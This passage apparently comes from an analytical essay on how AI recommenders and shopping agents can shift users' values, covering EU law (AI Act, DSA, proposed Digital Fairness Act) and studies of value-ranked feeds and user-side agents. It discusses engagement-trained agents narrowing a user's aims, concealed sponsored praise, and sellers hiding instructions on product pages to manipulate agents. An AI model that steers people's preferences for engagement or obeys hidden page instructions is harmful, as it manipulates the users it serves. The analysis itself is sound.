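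Three measures could partly remedy this. An independent body could record Ana's meta-preferences before she first uses the agent and ask about them again later. The shop could ask its holdout group the same questions to see whether the agent's users became more permissive than other customers. Developers could also treat meta-preferences as a delicate part of the world, in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, so that the agent got no reward for loosening them. Ana may change her mind for reasons unrelated to the agent, so the old record should not bind her forever, but the agent should not decide whether she has changed it.

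### Endorsement before, endorsement afterwards and the natural course

Whose judgement should count when a person's preferences have changed from $u_0$ to $u_1$? Let $M_0$ and $M_1$ be the person's meta-preferences before and after, and let $h$ be how the change came about. There are three candidates:

- **Before.** The change is acceptable if $M_0$ favours reaching $u_1$ by way of $h$.
- **Afterwards.** It is acceptable if $M_1$ favours it once the person knows $h$ in full.
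- **Natural course.** It is acceptable if $u_1$ is close to $u_1^{\text{base}}$, the preferences the person would have had under a baseline.

The comparison with a natural course uses neither $M$ nor $h$, so it doesn't account for what the person wants or how the change happened. The other two use both, but the agent may have helped produce $M_1$. The table shows plausible verdicts for Ana.

| Change | Before | Afterwards | Natural course |
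|---|---|---|---|
| She comes to value safety after an explanation | No view, since she had not thought about it | Accept | Reject |
| Secretly sponsored praise makes her value prestige | Reject | Could go either way | Reject |
| An engagement-trained agent narrows her aims | Reject | Accept, judged by her narrowed aims | Accept if ordinary ranked pages narrow people's aims just as much |
| She asks for help to enjoy mending, and it works | Accept | Accept | Reject |
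| She asks to care less about looks, then regrets it | Accept | Reject | Reject |

The engagement row is the hardest to judge. When Ana began using the agent, she would not have agreed to lose interest in repairs, but she may later look at the full record and see nothing wrong. Her approval carries less weight here than in the safety case, because the process she is approving also shaped her. The book experiments leave a similar doubt about the readers who kept their book after the debriefing.

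Full disclosure is unlikely to work unless it is specific. Telling Ana that "the agent personalises your experience" would not be enough. She would need to know, for example, that the agent raised client meetings in 31 of their 40 conversations while she raised them in two (invented numbers), and that its developers rewarded it for long conversations. Someone other than the agent should tell her. If she then asked the agent to talk about repairs again, her earlier acceptance would have depended on not knowing these facts.

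An operator can use different tests for different purposes. Permission given in advance is the best guide to what an agent may attempt, because the agent has not yet had a chance to influence it. The natural course is better for finding changes that need investigation. Informed endorsement afterwards can show which changes people want to reverse, and it allows for discoveries, such as the value of reflective strips, that nobody could have approved beforehand.

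### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

European Union law does not use any of these three tests. The closest provision, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). The European Commission's guidelines on interpreting it are not binding.

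*Prohibited practices*, a page from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that the conditions are cumulative, so a case must meet all of them. Applied to Ana's narrowed aims, the conditions give a mixed result.

| Condition in the Act | The engagement case |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Doubtful, because training produced the technique and nobody chose it |
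| The objective or the effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | An effect is enough, but a changed questionnaire score is not yet changed behaviour |
| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Possible, if the agent's users buy different things from the baseline group |
| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Unlikely for coats, more plausible for loans or medicines |

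A gradual shift in users' stated values would not by itself breach Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act. The shift would have to lead to harmful decisions, and a court would have to accept that a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative when it emerged from training. A holdout group could provide evidence that the shift changed users' decisions, but the study would have to record purchases as well as values.

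The safety explanation would not meet the first condition. Hiding the sponsor might meet it, since concealing a payment can be deceptive, but buying a disappointing coat would hardly count as significant harm. Under the Act's recitals, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are also not in themselves harmful manipulation.

### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates recommenders more directly. Four of its articles matter here:

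- **Article 27** requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them.
- **Article 34** requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess systemic risks at least once a year. They have to consider how the design of their recommenders contributes to those risks.
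- **Article 35** requires the same companies to reduce the risks they find, for example by testing and adapting their recommenders.
- **Article 38** requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling.

None of these articles prohibits a shift in values. Under Article 27, Ana might learn that the length of a conversation affects what she sees, but not that her own aims have narrowed. Articles 34 and 35 fit a gradual shift better, because they concern effects on whole populations and do not require intent or a particular harmful decision. The risks they cover include negative effects on fundamental rights, consumer protection, civic discourse, minors and mental well-being. If an agent narrowed people's political interests, its operator could hardly ignore the effect on civic discourse, but a shift from valuing durability to valuing prestige doesn't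 fit any of these categories as clearly.

Regulators have already used the DSA against engagement-driven design. Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports that in July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that features of Facebook and Instagram, including infinite scrolling and personalised recommendations, may breach the DSA. The finding was about dependence on social media, so it only indirectly supports a case about values.

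Article 38 would let Ana get recommendations that don't use her stored profile, but it is unclear what a conversation without profiling would be. EU data protection law defines profiling broadly, as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their preferences. A list of coats sorted by price clearly involves no profiling, but an agent that adapts to what Ana said a minute ago may be profiling her. A shop that sells only its own stock is not an online platform under the DSA, so these four articles would not cover its agent.

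### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a Digital Fairness Act. It still has to pass through the EU's legislative procedure, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), dated 4 December. The rules would apply 12 months after the final act entered into force.

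Article 10 of the proposal would ban any trader's online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but that article applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer and data protection law already cover. Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface, including Ana's shop.

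A gradual shift in what users say they value could meet this test more easily than the AI Act's, because this test requires neither intent nor significant harm. The shift would still have to affect economic behaviour, so an authority would have little basis for a case if customers reported different values but bought the same coats. The authority would also need to treat the agent's questions as part of how the trader designs or operates an interface.

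The proposal has a more specific rule for the hidden sponsor. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes Article 26, which covers software that can conclude contracts for consumers. On first use, consumers would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some purchases or none. If the agent's provider received a payment for proposing a contract, or had another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and obtain confirmation regardless of the consumer's choice. This would cover a secret payment at the point of purchase, but not necessarily the slanted questions and descriptions that came before it.

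Concealing a commercial motive can already break the Directive's rules on misleading omissions, which the proposal carries over. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), even accurate information would count as misleading if it was likely to deceive the average consumer and change their decision. The lopsided praise in the book experiments might therefore be open to challenge, even though most of it was not demonstrably false.

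Under Article 17, consumers must be able to switch off certain features of a product if its developers intend it to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could reasonably foresee that it will. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* lists continuous content, notifications unrelated to the user's activity, rewards for regular use and features that simulate personal relationships. It adds that if developers had refined a feature to increase the time people spent on the product, the company's own tests could show that the effect was foreseeable. Ana could silence the agent's reminders under this rule, but she could not switch off the choice of topics that narrowed her aims unless it fell under one of the listed features.

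The opt-out may change during the negotiations. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes members of the European Parliament who object that it leaves the responsibility with users. The Social Democratic group wants non-personalised recommendations by default and explicit consent for addictive features. Such consent would be a form of advance endorsement, but only of the feature, not of the changes it might cause.

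The proposal would ban false claims that a product is nearly sold out, but William Fry points out that Article 10 does not mention merchants who manipulate a shopper's agent rather than the shopper, for example by hiding instructions on a product page. Other rules might apply, depending on whether the agent's decision counts as the shopper's.

All these cases would be hard to prove, because the company holds the logs, training objectives and test results. Article 34 of the proposal (unrelated to Article 34 of the DSA) would let courts and authorities order traders to disclose evidence of how an online practice works, with protection for trade secrets. In Ana's case, disclosure could reveal who first brought up client meetings and what the developers had rewarded.

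## User control and fairness: whose values the recommender serves

Most of the rules above concern what companies must avoid or disclose. A recommender could also let its users decide which values it promotes. Ana might ask for more about nature and less about reputation, and the system would reorder what she sees. She would then control which way the system pushes her values, but it might still push them a long way.

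### Ranking a feed by chosen values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built such a system for posts on X. It works in three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each post and scores how strongly it expresses each of Schwartz's nineteen values, from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed).
2. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more). Untouched weights stay at 0.
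3. The system multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. Tied posts keep the platform's order.

In symbols, post $i$ gets

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{v} w_v\, s_{i,v},$$

where $w_v$ is the user's weight for value $v$ and $s_{i,v}$ is the post's score on it. Suppose Ana sets nature to 1, achievement to 0.25 and face (her public image) to −0.5. Three invented posts would rank like this:

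| Post | Nature | Achievement | Face | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to mend a coat lining | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Film star wears an old gown again | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1.5 |
| What to wear to a client meeting | 0 | 4 | 6 | −2.0 |

The sum is easy to explain to users, but it cannot represent conditional wishes, such as wanting posts about caring only when the subject is politics.

The model's labels are about as reliable as one person's judgement. On 4,562 posts that people had also rated, the model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while individual raters differed from the other raters' average by 1.07.

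Jahanbakhsh and colleagues then tested whether people could tell that a feed followed their values. In the first experiment, 141 people in the United States completed a values questionnaire, then compared pairs of unlabelled feeds made from posts in their own X feeds. One feed in each pair kept X's order, and the other put posts expressing one of the person's top values first. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could adjust all nineteen sliders or only a limited number, with limits ranging from one to five.

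| | Picked the value-ranked feed | Share who recognised it, if everyone else guessed |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, one value from the questionnaire | 76.1% | 52% |
| Second experiment, one slider changed | 72.6% | 45% |
| Second experiment, several sliders changed | 61.5% | 23% |
| Second experiment, everyone | 63.4% | 27% |

The last column is a rough correction for guessing, since random choices would be right half the time. It suggests that about a quarter of people who adjusted several values could recognize their settings in the result. Recognition fell between one slider and several, but did not fall significantly further as people changed more. The size of the drop is uncertain because the comparison between one slider and several was exploratory and people partly chose how many to change.

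The value-ranked feeds also differed greatly from X's own. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every possible pair of posts in two rankings:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The rank correlation between X's ranking and the value ranking is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. It averaged 0.06 across 188 feeds from the 47 people who could adjust every slider. On average, about 53% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings and 47% were in the opposite order, so knowing X's ranking would hardly help predict the value ranking.

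Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The τ of 0.06 alone cannot establish this, because shuffling the posts at random would also give an average near zero. The recognition results are better evidence that the new order was related to people's choices. The low τ also doesn't mean that the system was free of engagement's influence, since every post came from a feed that X had already selected.

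### Do value controls limit influence?

People can recognise their values in a feed even if the feed has changed those values. Suppose Ana's feed makes her care more about nature, and she moves the slider up to match. She would recognise her new values in the feed as easily as she recognised her old ones. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' experiments cannot show whether anyone's values changed, because each person took part in a single session and answered the questionnaire only before the task.

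Value ranking could either reduce or increase a feed's influence on what users value. It could reduce it by removing engagement from the final ordering. Posts in participants' original feeds expressed personal values much more strongly than social ones, with pleasure and novelty at the top, while participants' own settings favoured concern for others. But re-ranking made the feed express values more strongly overall, because posts that expressed none scored zero. Someone who asks for posts about tradition might end up with a feed full of people arguing for it.

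The sliders are an imperfect record of values too. The average correlation between a person's slider settings and questionnaire scores was 0.39. Some of the gap may be noise, but people can also value something without wanting to read about it. For example, someone who cares a lot about personal safety may not want a feed full of stories about burglaries.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can shape their feeds, for example by keeping each value's prevalence within some percentile of what the whole population sees. This would stop people from muting opposing values completely, but it would also overrule some of their choices and would limit what they see rather than how much they change. Testing whether value ranking limits influence would require a holdout of several months, with the ordinary feed as the baseline.

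### Requests in ordinary language

Some platforms already let people say in words what they want to see. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes one such control on Threads, its text-based social network. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, such as posts about podcasts. Threads then adjusts that user's feed for three days. Meta launched the feature in the United States, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom.

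Instagram's related control, "Your Algorithm", lets users see and correct the interests the system has inferred for them. According to Android Central's *'Dear Algo,' Threads made it easy for me to control my feed's*, it started in December with Reels, Instagram's short videos, and Instagram planned to extend it to search and the main feed. Meta's *User Control* describes both controls as ways to enter topic preferences.

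Topics are easier to request than values, but they are a poor substitute. If Ana asks for more posts about fashion, she may get mending tutorials or advice on impressing clients. Unlike a stored profile, the three-day limit prevents a passing interest from shaping the feed for a year. The public format is more questionable, because people may ask for what they want others to see them asking for. They can also repost someone else's request and apply it to their own feed, which gives people another way to influence each other's tastes.

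All these controls work only if the platform honours the request. An auditor could check whether it does by comparing paired accounts, only one of which posts a request.

### Agents on the user's side

Users who do not trust the platform could put their own agent between themselves and its recommender. In *iAgent*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this a shield. Their agent reads the user's instruction, looks up relevant information and reorders the platform's list. A second version, i²Agent, also builds a profile from that user's history and feedback, without using data from anyone else.

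In one test, each list contained a book the user had chosen and nine random ones. i²Agent put the chosen book first 35% of the time, compared with 31% for the best existing method. However, a language model had written the users' instructions from their later reviews. The researchers filtered out many instructions that gave the answer away, but real shoppers make their requests before they choose a book.

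The evidence that the agent shields people from advertising is weaker. Xu and colleagues inserted irrelevant items as adverts and measured how often the agent kept them out of the top places. For books, i²Agent kept them out of the top three 70% of the time, but a random order would do about as well if each list had one advert among ten or eleven items. For Yelp businesses, the figure was 84%, which was better than chance.

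The agent also made copying mistakes. Without a check, about 12% of its book lists did not match the items the platform had supplied. Comparing the two lists and retrying after a mismatch reduced this to 0.4%. The check confirms only that the items are the same, not that their order suits the user.

An agent that only reorders a list can't help if nothing suitable is on it. The agent in Sato's *AgentRecommender* (2026) opens one of the platform's recommended items, adds the recommendations on that page to its candidates, and repeats this up to eight times before choosing ten items. Sato asked it for five films from before 1990 and five later ones. The platform's list never met this request, while the agent's did in 68% of cases. When the request was for five cheap household goods and five expensive ones, the agent's list met it in 64% of cases and the platform's in 16%.

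Further searching did not help much with prices. Sato attributes this to the agent having to guess prices from product names. Ana's agent could similarly guess that a coat is durable because its name contains "heritage". It would also miss any coat it could not reach within eight steps through the platform's links.

*Who Are We Recommending To?*, a position paper by Spotify researchers (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman et al., 2026), considers which decisions people can hand over to an agent. Delegation works best when people can state their preferences in advance, the agent can check the result, and mistakes are minor or easy to reverse. Reordering printer paper meets all three conditions. Choosing a dress for a wedding fails the first two, because the buyer forms her preference while looking and only she can judge the result. The paper also warns that sellers will try to manipulate agents, and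 that it may be hard to tell whether a poor choice came from bad data, the model or a misread request.

Even an agent that works for Ana could shape her preferences through the questions it asks, the examples it chooses and the notes it keeps about her. If no seller pays the agent's provider, working for her removes a reason to steer her towards a seller's product, but it does not prevent accidental influence.

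### When some groups change more than others

A recommender can serve two groups equally well and still change one much more than the other. Suppose a shop runs a trial in which 1,000 people use its agent and 1,000 use ranked pages. A fifth of the people in each arm have just started their first job. The numbers are invented, and influence is measured in standard deviations on the personal-focus axis.

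| | First job | Other customers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per arm | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Agent users who took its first suggestion | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Satisfaction with the agent, out of 5 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Influence | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 95% interval | 0.22 to 0.62 | −0.08 to 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.19 |

The agent often mentions client meetings to people in their first job. These customers come to care more about their image, and they like the smart coats the agent then recommends. Other customers get durable coats and like those. Both measures of quality compare the recommendations with what people want by the end of the conversation, so the recommendations score equally well whether the agent satisfied an existing wish or helped create it. If the shop had set its limit at 0.2, the average would be within it, although the whole interval for people in their first job lies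 above it.

The natural measure of unequal influence is the difference between the two effects:

$$\Delta = \tau_1 - \tau_2, \qquad \text{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\text{SE}(\tau_1)^2 + \text{SE}(\tau_2)^2}.$$

$\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the influence estimates for the groups, not Kendall's τ, and SE is the standard error. Each group needs its own baseline, because people starting a job might become more concerned with their image even without the agent. In the example, $\Delta$ is 0.40 with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.62, which is good evidence that the agent affected the groups differently.

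A statistically significant effect in one group and not in the other does not show that the groups differ, though analysts often report it as a difference. Suppose the effects were 0.25 and 0.10, each with a standard error of 0.10. Only the first would be significant, but the difference of 0.15 would have a standard error of 0.14 and could easily be due to chance.

Detecting unequal influence requires a large sample. If one group makes up a fifth of participants, a study needs about 2,450 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the effect on that group and the effect on everyone else. Detecting an average effect of the same size takes 393 per arm. By the earlier noise estimate, a study the size of *Deflecting the Value Compass* could reliably detect a difference between two equal halves of its participants only if the difference was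 at least about 0.64 points, which is larger than the average shift. The average shift in a study this small is therefore weak evidence about whether some people moved much further than others.

Some evidence shows how unequal influence might begin with unequal exposure. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used the YouTube histories of 97 people in the United States. Language models reordered the 30 videos that YouTube recommended at each point, using summaries of the last ten videos the person had watched. The researchers asked the models only to personalise the order in one prompt, and in another also asked them to broaden the range of topics and views and rank conspiratorial or extreme videos lower.

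The table shows the probability that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above another video in the same list. A value of 0.5 means the ranking favoured neither kind.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation only | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| With the added constraints | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

YouTube's own order scored 0.48, so on two of the three models, a request for personalisation that never mentioned politics moved such videos up for people who had watched them before. The same instruction could affect two users quite differently. A simpler method that matched videos to the user's history by textual similarity scored 0.68, so language models were not the only cause.

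These figures come from right-leaning viewing sessions, because the data had too few left-leaning ones for the main analysis. The labels were also rough. When Ghasemian and colleagues compared them with human judgements, only 62% of the videos the model flagged were conspiratorial or extreme. No one was shown the reordered lists, so the study shows how what people saw would have differed, but not whether this would have changed what they value.

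The constraints removed most of the relevance the language models had added, but the lists still matched people's interests at least as well as YouTube's order. The constraints also put the researchers' judgement about extreme content ahead of the viewer's apparent taste. That may be the right choice, but it means whoever writes the prompt helps decide whose values the ranking serves.

### Default values and values that are hard to express

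When a user says nothing about values, the agent still has to choose. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested four web agents on 14 tasks, using copies of shopping, travel, restaurant and housing sites. Some instructions included one of six values, such as tradition, or one of six concrete preferences, such as vegan food. Others gave only the task. The researchers analysed 427 completed runs.

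Without guidance, the agents tended to favour low prices, and they relied on ratings and popularity when price did not decide the choice. Every carton of milk and pair of headphones they chose was among the cheapest 40% on offer. Only 55 runs had no guidance. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents may have other defaults.

Telling agents which value to follow helped, but the page could override that instruction. Agents told to be frugal consistently took the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable ones without a badge cost less. An agent told to respect tradition planned to look for family-owned cafés, then filtered by star rating and picked the first result. GPT-4o took an average of 5.9 steps on tasks without promotional badges and 2.6 on tasks with them. The tasks with badges were different from those without, which may explain some of the gap,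 although the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for the type of task.

These defaults favour users who happen to share them. Someone who wants the cheapest popular coat can say nothing and do well. Ana has to explain that she wants one that will last, and then hope that the agent does not treat a bestseller badge as proof of durability. Gebreegziabher and colleagues argue that people with different values should be equally able to steer an agent. One way to test this is to record how often its choices fit each value with and without an instruction (invented numbers):

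| Value | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Frugality | 80% | 90% |
| Tradition | 20% | 50% |

Instructions improve the traditional user's result by 30 points and the frugal user's by 10. But the traditional user still gets a worse result after explaining their values than the frugal user gets without explaining theirs. Developers should therefore compare final rates as well as improvements.

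Some values are also harder to express through a recommender. In the first experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, people recognised feeds ranked by self-transcendence values 86.1% of the time on average, compared with 67.6% for openness to change. For interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting others, the rate was 47.1%, no better than guessing, though that figure comes from only 17 comparisons. People who care most about the values that are harder to express might get less from sliders. But X may already have shown plenty of posts about openness, in which case re-ranking had less to change and those users were not badly served.

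### Conflicts between users, providers and platforms

Other parties besides Ana have an interest in what the agent recommends. Coat makers want customers to see their products, the platform wants commissions, and people who live near a dye works may want shoppers to buy fewer new coats. In *Fair Agents*, Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026) propose giving each party its own agent. Each agent ranks the options according to its party's aims, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

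Forster and colleagues prefer voting to letting the agents negotiate in conversation, where an agent that speaks first or argues more fluently can dominate. Voting also makes it possible to trace how much each party affected the result. They suggest measuring each agent's *fairness regret*, the gap between the best outcome by that agent's own standard and the one the system chose. They have not yet tested this framework.

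One of the voting rules they suggest, the Borda count, gives points by rank. With three coats, an agent's first choice gets 2 points, its second 1 and its third 0. In this invented example, Ana's agent and the local residents' agent both rank the repairable coat first, the basic one second and the designer one third. The sellers' agent ranks them in the opposite order.

| Agents voting | Repairable | Basic | Designer |
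|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, residents, sellers | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| The same, plus the platform | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The same, plus advertisers | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The platform and the advertisers rank the coats in the same order as the sellers. Nobody's preferences change between the rows, but the designer coat moves from last place to first because commercial interests have three agents instead of one. Ana's regret, measured in Borda points, rises from 0 to 2. The framework allows designers to split one party among several agents, so they could decide the outcome before any vote. To make this visible, a platform could publish which agents vote and how much each vote counts, and let an auditor rerun the vote with one agent left out.
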